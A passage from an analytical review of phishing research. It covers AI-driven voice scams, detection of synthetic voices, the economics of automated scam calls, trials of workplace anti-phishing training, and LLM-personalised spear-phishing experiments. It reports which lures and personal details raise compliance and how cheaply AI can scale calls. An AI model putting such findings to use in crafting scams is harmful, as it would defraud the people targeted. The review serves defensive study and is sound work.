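| Examples of what to protect, such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) |
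| A video about protecting information, which said phone scammers had targeted the company | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The decline is much too steep to be due to chance. The four groups took part one after another instead of being randomly assigned, but it's hard to see how a difference in recruitment could have more than halved the rate. The warnings had the most effect on the chief executive's phone number, which 18 of 20 secretaries disclosed in the first group and 6 of 20 in the last. Disclosures of the Social Security number fell only from 14 to 8, perhaps because people already knew it was private.

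The 77% is a poor estimate of how many people an AI caller could deceive. Those secretaries had a job that consisted of helping callers, and nobody had told them to keep anything secret. Even the later groups had nothing of their own to lose. Four of the studies asked for a Social Security number, which makes the effect of role-play easier to see:

| Study | Caller | Number requested | People who gave it |
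|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Recording | Last four digits of their own | 148 of 3,000 called (4.9%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Live person | Last four digits of their own | Nearly 5% of 644 called |
| Harris and colleagues | Live person | Their own, in full | 1 of 58 reached (1.7%) |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | AI | An invented one | 40 of 80 reached (50%) |

Many of the people in the first two studies never picked up the phone. If we count only those who spoke to the agent, the rate among the older adults rises to roughly 15%, still far below 50%. Tu and colleagues' figure also includes people who entered false digits. The AI might have been more persuasive than the other callers, but the main experiment had no human callers for comparison, and its participants were asked for a number that belonged to nobody, which is much easier to give away than a real one.

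The ViKing experiment supports the conclusions that an AI system can carry a scam call through to the end and that explicit warnings reduce disclosure in a role-play. It can't be used to estimate what share of a bank's customers would comply.

The experiment also gives little help in predicting who would disclose information. Age, gender, education and profession had no significant association with disclosure, although age came close (p = 0.06), and the sample of 240 was too small to reliably detect any but fairly large effects. Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the information, 48 put the caller off instead of refusing, for example by suggesting that the caller email the company's general address. The experiment ended there, but a real attacker could have followed up.

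### Hearing a scam and saying what one would do

In the largest study of AI voices, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults without making any phone calls. Each participant heard a recording of a caller or read a transcript. The scam scenarios were a problem with a Mastercard account, a problem with a Gmail account, a request for a donation, a police call about a grandmother and a call from a sister in distress. The researchers used voices from six AI systems and, for comparison, human voices.

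Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would comply with the scam or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36%, for the call from a sister in distress, whose voice was an AI clone. Compared with the Mastercard call, the odds of compliance were 5.3 times as high for the sister call, around three times as high for the donation and grandmother calls, and about the same for the Gmail call. The sister call's rate and odds ratio imply a rate of roughly 10% for the Mastercard call. When a human read the donation request, 33% said yes or were unsure, so an AI voice isn't necessary for a high rate.

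These percentages include people who said they might comply as well as those who said they would, and all of them were answering calmly at a computer. Someone who gets such a call might panic, or might never pick up. The cloned voice also wasn't that of the participant's own sister, so the survey may have missed most of what makes such a call frightening. The ranking of the stories is probably more reliable than the rates, since all participants faced the same artificial conditions.

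Two small studies used familiar voices. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* cites an experiment in which female colleagues phoned 50 employees, and 32% of the employees gave away their online banking details. The employees already knew the callers, so the result roughly indicates how persuasive a familiar voice can be. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), researchers cloned the voices of participants' relatives and friends and placed calls that seemed to come from those people's numbers. The 14 participants found the combination highly persuasive, especially for a family emergency, but the group was too small to estimate a compliance rate.

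In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants found the caller, whether they thought the voice was human or AI. This finding is of limited use for forecasting because the same person rated the recording and said whether they would comply, and anyone inclined to comply would naturally call the recording persuasive. The ratings would have to come from other people before the call. If one group's ratings predicted how a second group responded, an employer could use them to judge which scams were most dangerous, much as the Phish Scale does for emails.

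### Recognising a synthetic voice

People are bad at telling AI voices from human ones. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 short scam openings to 22 listeners, half in AI voices and half read by people from the same scripts. Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence.

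Listeners scored well below 50%, which suggests that they heard differences between the human and AI voices but misinterpreted them. Bhatti and colleagues conclude instead that listeners couldn't distinguish the voices. Many listeners took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both the human and AI voices. The clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may depend on those four voices as much as on AI speech in general.

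The much larger survey by Heiding and colleagues also found that people were poor at telling AI voices from human ones. Participants correctly identified AI voices 70% of the time, but human voices only 24% to 46% of the time. They suspected AI in most voices, including most of the human ones. People who often used AI did no better than those who never did.

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes two experiments with 300 Scottish listeners. Those who learned that AI can imitate Scottish accents became less likely to assume that a voice was human, but they were no better at telling AI voices from human ones. Warnings about voice scams had little effect unless they included this information.

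Getting better at recognising synthetic voices may not help people much. The scam that tricked 10% of recipients at Arizona State University used a synthetic voice from 2017. One person there gave the synthetic voice as a reason for doubt, but many legitimate organisations use automated voices and human callers can be scammers too, so recognising a synthetic voice doesn't show whether a call is honest. Recognition would be most useful when a caller claims to be a particular person, because a caller who claims to be your sister but has a synthetic voice is almost certainly lying. None of these studies tested whether people who recognise a voice as synthetic during a real call are less likely to comply.

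### What automation does to the cost

A human scammer can hold only one conversation at a time and has to be paid even for time spent on people who hang up. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a human caller on US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six AI systems they considered would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. They conclude that the main risk from today's AI callers is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion, though they don't rule out the latter for future systems.

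Building such a system would cost an estimated $16,000 in labour. An attacker making one call at a time would need between 226 and 655 days of continuous calling to earn that back. With a hundred calls at once and the same profit on each, it would take about two to seven days.

The profit estimates are uncertain because nobody in the survey paid anything, and a small error in the compliance rate could turn a profit of $1 an hour into a loss. Using American wages for the human callers also favors AI in the comparison, since scammers can hire people in countries where wages are much lower. In reply to a comment on costs, Heiding pointed to earlier work in which AI was cheaper than even those workers, but that work was about email.

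Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each successful ViKing call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how strongly they had warned the participants. Combined with the success rates, these figures imply that each attempt cost about 39 cents. If only 5% of people complied, which seems more realistic for sensitive information, each success would cost about $8, still cheap for access to a bank account.

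The argument from cost is convincing because it holds even if AI is worse than people at deception. A system that succeeds half as often as a skilled con artist but makes a hundred times as many calls will deceive fifty times as many people. Cheap calls could also change who the victims are. A human scammer has reason to concentrate on people with savings who are likely to answer the phone. If a call costs cents, almost anyone is worth calling, and records of past victims would be a worse guide to future ones.

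Criminals have already begun to automate their calls. Friends Against Scams, a UK campaign, describes a 2025 insulation scam that targeted elderly or vulnerable homeowners. The callers used software that played recorded phrases in British accents to imitate a live person. The security company Group-IB has since found a more advanced system in a criminal service aimed at bank customers in Mexico. In that system, a language model conducts the whole conversation through a synthetic voice.

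## What training changes

Most large employers train their staff against phishing, often because a regulator requires it. They mainly use annual courses and embedded training. An annual course is typically a set of online videos followed by a quiz. It teaches the warning signs of phishing, on the theory that people fall for attacks because they don't know them. Embedded training, the teaching page that appears after someone fails a simulation, draws on research into learning by doing. The employee makes a real decision about an email, gets it wrong and finds out within seconds, when the lesson should be easiest to absorb.

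### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues published a test of both kinds of training in 2025. In 2023, UC San Diego Health randomly assigned its 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or contextual. A static page contained written advice, and an interactive page had questions about an example email. A contextual page used the email the person had just clicked on as its example. The hospital varied the order of the ten lures within each group so that a run of easy emails wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

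Averaged across the ten lures, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. After adjustment for the lure, the month and each person's earlier clicks, the odds ratio was 0.905 (95% interval 0.863 to 0.950), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the benefit was small compared with the differences between lures, as six of the ten show:

| Lure | Control group | Average of the four trained groups |
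|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

An attacker who switched from the Outlook email to the vacation email would gain about 29 points, many times what training took away.

The 1.7-point difference is an average over everyone in the trained groups, including people who had never clicked and so had never seen a training page. The share of the whole workforce that had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it rose steadily, about three in ten recipients of a typical later email had already clicked on an earlier one. If the whole benefit came from those people, training cut their click rate by five or six points, a respectable effect. The 1.7-point figure is still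 the one that matters to the employer, because embedded training reaches people only after they click, and hundreds of employees first clicked on the eighth email.

Most people who reached a training page barely looked at it. Over half of sessions ended within ten seconds, and the person pressed the button to mark the training complete in only 24%. The recorded time was zero in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the page, though script-blocking software may have caused some of these zeros. First-time viewers finished the training about as rarely as people who had seen a training page before (23% and 24%), so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the lack of interest.

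Everyone at the hospital also had to take an annual security course, which left no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues instead checked whether people clicked more as time passed since the course, as they should if it worked and then wore off. They found no such increase. Each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, and staff who were overdue for it did no worse than those who had finished it within the past month. The same pattern would appear if the course's benefits lasted for more than a year, but that seems unlikely because scores on security quizzes usually fall back within months.

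### The few who finish

Among people in the trial who had seen interactive training, those who completed at least one session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who completed none (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.90). For someone with a 13% chance of clicking, that would mean a drop to about 11%.

The hospital randomly chose who would get the interactive page, but employees chose whether to finish it by answering every question or close it and go back to work. If careful people click on 10% of phishing emails and hasty people on 13%, and only careful people finish the training, the finishers will click less than the rest even if they learn nothing from the questions.

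Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation. If people who finished the training were simply more careful, those who finished a static page should also have been less likely to click phishing links, and they weren't (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.98 to 1.15). But finishing a static page only took pressing a button at the bottom. People finished 33% of sessions with the generic static page and 16% with the generic interactive one, so finishing the interactive page may have selected much more strongly for patience.

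Self-selection, rather than harm from the pages themselves, may also explain why each additional static training page that someone completed went with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. People saw a second page only if they clicked on a second email, so those who completed several were already unusually susceptible. The model adjusts for the number of past clicks, though probably not perfectly. Ho and colleagues accept that selection could account for both results. To separate the effect of training from selection, an employer would have to make a random half of its clickers finish the training.

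### When trained staff clicked more

Embedded training did worse in the 15-month company experiment in *Phishing in Organizations*. The company gave the training to a random half of the participants, who clicked 3,593 times, on roughly 6.1% of their emails. The untrained half clicked 3,087 times, on roughly 5.2% of theirs. The trained half also took more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155). The training page was a fair example of its kind, since a specialist firm had designed it according to published guidelines and included a video and quizzes.

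The researchers suspect that the page made people feel protected. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This is weak evidence, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page.

A much simpler measure worked far better in the same experiment. The company put a short warning above the simulated emails for a random third of the participants. That group clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 times for the third who saw no warning.

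### Employees as detectors

Employees can also protect each other by reporting suspicious emails, which lets the security team delete the remaining copies. *Phishing in Organizations* was the first public test of this idea in a large company. Participants reported 9.4% of the simulated emails and kept reporting throughout the 15-month study. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour.

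Suppose a criminal sends the same email to 100 people at such a company, and nine of them report it. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes and a 35% chance of arriving within half an hour, the security team has about a 60% chance of hearing about the email within five minutes and a 98% chance within half an hour. Some people will have clicked by then. At the financial technology firm that Rozema and Davis studied, the median report took 21 minutes, and the first click often came before the first report.

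The reports created a manageable workload for the IT department. Software sorted most of them, leaving staff about one and a half decisions a day for a reporting workforce of 21,000. Of all the reports, 68% were correct, or 79% if spam counts as correct. In the last five months, the reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails.

These benefits depend on many people getting the same email. Rozema and Davis think it is unclear how much early reports would help against personalised phishing, especially now that language models can write it.

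### Lesson, reminder or threat

A training page teaches people a lesson, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and may make them worry about what will happen next time. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these effects at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. They randomly assigned 4,554 staff to nine groups and sent them three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. In some groups, anyone who failed got a warning email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training.

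The most useful comparison is among people who gave away their credentials at least once. The numbers who did so again follow from the published percentages:

| Response to the first failure | People who failed | Failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 40 (31%) |
| Training page at once | 151 | 33 (22%) |
| Training the next day | 146 | 20 (14%) |
| Warning email | 136 | 21 (15%) |
| Warning email and training page | 143 | 20 (14%) |

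The warning email worked at least as well as the training page, and adding the page to the warning made no detectable difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder and that the training content adds little. Their 25 interviews support this. One employee said of the exercises that "the effectiveness lies in the repetition". Most of the interviewees who had seen the page hadn't read it, usually because they were busy or had already realized they had failed a test. The few who had read it felt they already knew the advice, even though they had fallen for all three emails.

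The reminder explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. Every reminder came with either a lesson or a threat, and a message copied to one's manager may do more than remind. The groups were also small, at about 140 people each, so the training page could have cut repeat failures by several more percentage points without the researchers being able to detect it.

The result for compulsory training is even less certain. People in the warning group had to take the training after a second failure, and Lain and colleagues found no significant benefit. But only 21 people in that group failed at least twice, and two of them failed all three tests, compared with ten of the 40 such people in the control group. If anything, the difference favours compulsory training, but there were far too few people to decide the question.

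Some interviewees thought the training page was a security feature that had just saved them from a real attack. This fits the false sense of security that the researchers suspected in the earlier experiment. Rewards didn't help either. Groups that could earn a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email neither reported more nor fell for fewer.

If training works mainly as a reminder, its effect should depend on how recent the reminder is. The Swiss employees got their emails at least two weeks apart, and those who saw a training page failed again clearly less often. UC San Diego Health sent its emails monthly and found a small benefit. The participants in *Phishing in Organizations* got an email about every two months, and training didn't help them. These workplaces differ in many other ways, though, and forgetting can't explain why the trained staff in that last study clicked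 more than the untrained staff.

### A compulsory course before the test

Rozema and Davis tested training that employees had to finish. One group watched lectures and took a quiz. A second group did the same and also worked through interactive exercises with sample emails. A small control group got no training until after the study. Each person received one simulated phishing email within three months.

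| Group | People | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the control group is too small to support the study's title, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. The group had only 462 people, so its click rate is uncertain by nearly three percentage points in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with a benefit as large as UC San Diego Health's 1.7 points, or with a similar harm. The results do make a large benefit very unlikely.

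The difficulty of the email mattered more than the training. Click rates were 7.0% for emails that the company's security staff had rated easy to detect, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The ratings are difficult to follow because the staff, using the NIST Phish Scale, rated a fake notice about an undelivered Gmail message easy and a fake performance review hard, although both had 16 cues and the same score for fit.

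Training may have helped more with hard emails than with easy ones. Its effect on clicking was nine to ten percentage points more favourable on hard emails (p = 0.002 for the lectures and p = 0.004 for the lectures with exercises). Part of that gap arises because trained people seem to have clicked more on the easy emails, so training probably prevented fewer than nine clicks per hundred hard emails. Rozema and Davis treat the overall interaction between training and difficulty as non-significant, although its p-value is 0.014, below the usual 0.05 threshold. The pattern could be real, but it relies on the few untrained people who got a hard email, probably fewer than 200. The effect of training on reporting showed no sign of varying with difficulty (p = 0.72).

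### Falling click rates at a bank

The evidence in favour of training includes some much larger improvements. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023), in *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale*, followed an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees through three rounds of simulated phishing:

| Round | Clicked | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 25% | 8% |
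| October 2021 | 13% | 13% |
| January 2022 | 7% | 18% |

Everyone who clicked saw a training page, and the institution also sent teaching material after the first round. There was no untrained group for comparison, and the lures changed every round. In July, about two-thirds of the emails were personalised with the recipient's name and a topic such as holiday gifts or parking, and 32% of those drew a click. In January, only 36% were personalised, and 12% of those drew a click. With July's mix of emails, the January click rate would have been about 9.5% instead of 7%.

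That is still a large fall from 25%, but less tempting lures could explain much of it, since renewing a COVID pass may be less tempting than choosing a holiday gift. At UC San Diego Health, 31% of people with no training clicked in the vacation email and under 2% in the Outlook one, so an employer that started with the first and ended with the second would have seen clicks fall without training anyone. The year-long programme that Tóth and colleagues studied also used many different lures, and unsafe actions fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

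Reports of personalised emails rose from 8% to 23%, which is somewhat better evidence that the Israeli staff learned something. Emails that were easier to recognise could also have contributed, but remembering to press a button is easier to learn than recognising a deception, and the staff had several chances to learn it.

Hillman and colleagues also varied the timing and content of the training. Branches got the material two days, one week or two weeks before the simulation, and some got general advice while others got an annotated example. Neither timing nor content made a clear difference, but these comparisons involved only 76 people in the second round and 218 in the third.

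### Pooled effects on knowledge and behaviour

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combines 69 studies of security training, including training on subjects other than phishing. It reports the effect as d, the average difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations. If d is 1, the average trained person does better than about 84% of untrained people.

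| Outcome | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes, intentions and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training had a large effect on what people knew and intended, and a smaller, uncertain effect on what they did. Psychologists would expect some gap, because intentions are generally easier to change than behaviour. But *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, published on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, argues that this gap is too large for that explanation alone. It suggests that a further reason may be that courses treat all security habits alike, even though choosing a password and judging an email may need different kinds of practice.

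Prümmer and colleagues describe the result as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour. That is too strong, because the interval for behaviour runs from slight harm to a large benefit. The pooled estimate, a d of 0.36, converts to an odds ratio of about 0.52, which would cut a 10% click rate to between 5% and 6%, a useful reduction for an employer. The odds ratio from the large randomised trial at UC San Diego Health corresponds to a d of only about 0.06. The pooled estimate may be so much higher partly because some of the behaviour studies relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

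An earlier meta-analysis, Bullee and Junger's *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (2020), was more favourable. It combined 37 effects from 19 experiments with 23,146 people. According to a summary by Koning and Bullee, the average effect was medium-sized, but about one in three interventions had no effect or a negative one. Demanding formats such as games did better than static text. Prümmer and colleagues also found larger effects for games and presentations than for some other methods, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

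### Why the studies disagree

Missing control groups and changing lures explain why programmes like the Israeli one look so successful, but not why trained participants usually recognise more phishing than untrained ones in controlled laboratory experiments.

Those experiments differ from a workplace partly in how much training people take in. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material, while most hospital employees spent less than a minute. The test differs too, because people taking a quiz know to look for phishing. If people at work mostly don't suspect anything, training can raise quiz scores a lot and hardly change click rates. This would also explain why Rozema and Davis found so little benefit from a course that everyone had finished.

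Short follow-up periods also make training look better. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which quiz scores rose right after training but four to five months later were no better than before it. In another, the gain was gone after a month. Bullee and Junger also found that effects decay, though only slightly. But an experiment cited by Hillman and colleagues found no significant benefit after 10 days and a significant one after 63, so the rate of decay is far from settled. An employer that trains staff once a year needs the effect to last a year, which a test within a week of training can't show.

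Publication bias could inflate the pooled effects even if every study is sound. Suppose training cuts clicking from 20% to 18%, and many teams test it on 100 trained and 100 untrained people. If 20 untrained people click, the result is statistically significant only if no more than about ten trained people do. A few teams will get such a result by luck. If the others don't publish, training will appear to halve the click rate, even though it actually prevents one click in ten. Large trials are less prone to this bias because they can detect small effects and are hard to abandon quietly after months of work with an employer.

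### The case for better training

Defenders of training can fairly reply that the large trials mostly tested bad training. Embedded training shows a lesson page only to people who click a link in a simulated phishing email, and most of them close it, so the trials are weak evidence about whether the lesson would work if people read it. On this view, employers should get people to practise often and teach them to stop and think instead of memorising warning signs.

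People who finished interactive training at UC San Diego Health clicked on fewer phishing links, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The Swiss experiment suggests that frequent reminders help for at least a few weeks. The best evidence for a different kind of lesson comes from a field experiment by Jensen and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Hydari and colleagues. It compared ordinary training in rules with mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and consider what they are being asked to do. Ten days later, the 355 students and staff received an email asking for their university credentials. Those with mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those given more training in rules or none at all. Adding graphics to the text of the training made no significant difference.

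This result fits the idea that people fail through inattention more than ignorance. But it comes from a single email sent at one university after ten days. The same lesson would need to work on several lures over many months before an employer could rely on it.

Making people finish the existing courses is less promising. The employees in Rozema and Davis's study had to finish theirs, and it didn't noticeably help. Ho and colleagues cite a study of hospital staff who had to take an intensive course after failing at least five simulations in two years. They still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards, although people with such a record might have done so even if the course had helped them.

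Ho and colleagues leave open the possibility that a very different kind of training would work much better, such as live teaching that responds to each person's misunderstandings, if employers could afford it. Even if every employee got the full 19% reduction in odds, the best result from their own trial, about 27% would still fall for the vacation email, down from 31%.

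## When AI writes the email for one recipient

Most of the emails in those training trials went to hundreds or thousands of people with identical wording. Writing to each person individually requires researching them first, which used to take too long for all but the most valuable targets. A language model can now do both the research and the writing for a few cents. Before such models existed, adapting an email to its recipients raised compliance by a factor of about 1.5 in the experiments that Sommestad and Karlzén pooled, although most adaptations were superficial.

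### AI-personalised email at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what AI adds. The researchers ran their experiment on 7,741 staff of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of its regular phishing training. Web searches for their email addresses found public information about 4,010 of the staff (52%). For most of these people, AI models condensed the search results into a profile, picked a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote an email, typically about a conference, a collaboration or a seminar. The models were small versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, released in late 2024 and early 2025, and each could run on a single graphics card.

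For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote individual emails to 100 people chosen at random from the same 4,010, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails. One was a fake password reset for the university's file-sharing service, adapted from an earlier training email. The other, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), invited staff to a survey about internal communication.

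| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a 10.0% click rate for AI-personalised emails because, for that group, it divides by the 3,310 emails sent instead of the 3,177 delivered. It also reports that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, but 10.0% is 2.6 times the 3.9% rate for all generic emails. The odds ratio for those two rates is 2.74. The click rate for AI-personalised and human-personalised emails combined is also 2.74 times the rate for generic emails.

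A bigger problem is that everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while 85% of those who got a generic one had none. The group without public information may include more temporary staff and abandoned accounts. About 17% of the emails to that group failed to arrive, compared with 4% of the AI-personalised ones.

The researchers also sent generic emails to a random 600 of the people who did have public information. Of the 547 who received one, 32 clicked (5.9%). Compared with that group, AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5), an increase of 4.5 percentage points. This gain is much closer to the estimate from before AI than to a tripling.

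Even the 1.8 may not come entirely from personal detail, because the personalised emails also used different stories. Nobody got a conference invitation without personal details, so we can't tell how well one would have done. At UC San Diego Health, where the lures weren't personalised, the best did 17 times as well as the worst.

The comparison between the AI and the human writer is fairer, since both wrote to people with public information and used the same invented senders. The human's emails had more than twice the click rate of the AI's. With only 99 delivered, their true click rate could be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's result. One person wrote all of them, so another expert might have done better or worse.

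All these rates come from staff whom the university had warned, a week before the first emails, that a phishing exercise was coming. The warning linked to training material and asked them to delete anything suspicious. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter. If the filter would have caught many of them, a criminal sending the same emails would get lower rates.

### Whether a bigger online presence means more risk

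Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups of about equal size, by the length of the profile that the AI had compiled. Combining the two generic emails gives these click rates:

| Public profile | Generic email | AI-personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | – |
| Short | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| Long | 5.5% | 6.3% |

People with the most information online clicked about half as often as the others, though one might expect them to be the easiest to deceive with a personalised email. Personalisation seems to have had almost no effect on them.

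The researchers attribute this result to how the models used the profiles. They argue that the AI stuck closely to the facts when it had only a few, but paraphrased and drifted off the subject when it had more. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the differences are small. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in a short or medium one. Since 17% of a long profile is usually more words than 18% of a short one, the emails to the long-profile group may have contained more personal material than those to the short-profile group.

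Differences between the people seem at least as likely an explanation. Staff with long profiles are probably the more established academics, who already get many invitations to unfamiliar conferences and may delete them by habit. They clicked on the password and survey emails about as often as everyone else, so they don't appear to be more careful in general. Profile length also measures online presence imperfectly, because the AI sometimes combined people with similar names into one profile.

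Choosing whom to protect by the amount of public information about them would have worked worse than choosing at random. The third of these staff with the longest profiles made 66 of the 330 clicks, or 20%, while a random third would have made about 33%.

Having any public information at all matters more than how much there is, because this kind of attacker can't personalise an email to someone it can't find. Extra material may add little. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) analysed posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and found that most of the useful information came from the first few posts. By the tenth, each new post added almost nothing on their main measure. Deleting half of a long posting history may therefore not make it much harder to personalise an email to that person.

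The Braunschweig results also suggest that a generic simulation can miss differences that appear once the emails are personalised. The three groups were about equally susceptible to generic emails, judging by their clicks, but two were roughly twice as susceptible as the third to personalised emails. As in the example of Ann and Ben, personalisation may have changed the ranking, but this is far from certain. Only ten to twelve people in each group clicked on a generic email, and chance could explain a difference this large in the effect of personalisation (p is about 0.13).

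### Why another experiment got 54%

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) reported much higher click rates in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Emails adapted from real spam got clicks from 12% of recipients. An email by human experts got clicks from 54%, as did emails that AI had researched and written. When people checked the AI's work and corrected it where necessary, the rate was 56%. GPT-4o did most of the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails.

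The two experiments differ in almost everything that could affect a click rate:

| | Braunschweig | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The staff of one university | Volunteers from universities, for a $5 gift card or donation |
| What they expected | A phishing exercise | Targeted marketing emails |
| Information used | Whatever a search for their address found | The same kind of search, helped by the workplace and field they had given |
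| AI models | Small ones run locally | Two of the leading models of 2024 |
| Clicks on AI-personalised email | 10% | 54% |

People who sign up to receive emails based on their interests have a good reason to open one and click. The email's topic also suited them, because students and researchers want research opportunities more than a university's accountants or technicians do. Even the spam had a 12% click rate, about three times the rate for generic emails at Braunschweig. This suggests the participants and the setting account for much of the gap. Better models may account for some of the rest, but we can't separate their effect from the other changes.

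For an employer forecasting clicks across a whole workforce, 10% is the more relevant figure, though it could be too low for staff who have had no warning. At the Israeli financial institution, personalised emails written by humans drew clicks from 32% of recipients in one round and 12% in another, so no single rate will fit every workplace.

The result that AI matched human experts is also weaker than it sounds, because with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could have been more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that the experts wrote one email, about a multidisciplinary research project, and sent it to all 24 people in their group. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, so the experiment compared individual AI emails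 with a single well-aimed human one.

Eleven of the 24 human-written emails also contained a formatting mistake that extended the link over the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. These numbers are too small to show whether the mistake increased clicks, so the overall click rate of 54% is an uncertain estimate of what the rate would have been without it.

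### Fluent writing and personal detail

There is little sign that fluent AI text by itself raises click rates above those of a competent human writer, although bad grammar gave away a lot of phishing until recently. At Braunschweig, the AI's generic email did about as well as the human one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), by Bethany and colleagues, describes a similar comparison among roughly 9,000 employees of another university, using emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails worked as well as those by communications professionals, and in some cases better.

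Two even larger trials also tested AI-written emails that weren't personalised. According to Czybik and colleagues, Weinz and colleagues (2025) studied 36,699 people in several organisations and found click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. Sniegowski (2025) studied 23,743 people and found that AI-written emails often seemed more credible. Fluent AI text probably helps most when the criminal writes poorly or doesn't know the recipients' language, but none of these comparisons used a bad human writer.

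The effect of personal detail is easier to see in a survey, where the same person can judge several versions. For *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Brigham Young University asked 180 US workers about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote each of them eight phishing emails, using four levels of personal detail. Participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

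| Information given to the AI | Convincing (0–100) | Said they would click |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Plus name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Plus responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Plus a co-worker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Participants only said whether they would click, so these percentages don't show how many people would click on a real email. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. People were about 1.35 times as likely to say they would click when the email included all the detail, and only the last level was clearly different from the first.

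Much of that last step seems to be linked to mentioning the co-worker. At the highest level, 300 of the 358 emails did so, and people said they would click on 47.3% of them. The published figures imply that people said the same of only about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, a lower rate than for emails with almost no personal detail. The AI chose which emails would mention the co-worker, so those emails may have differed in other ways too. The result still agrees with the early experiment in which an email from a friend did far better than one from a stranger.

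Personal details can also make people suspicious. In the participants' explanations, a third of the remarks about personal relevance were reasons for suspicion, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person whose email asked for lesson plans said, "I don't do lesson plans". The AI that researched the 101 volunteers identified the wrong person in only 4% of cases, but it started with their workplace and field.

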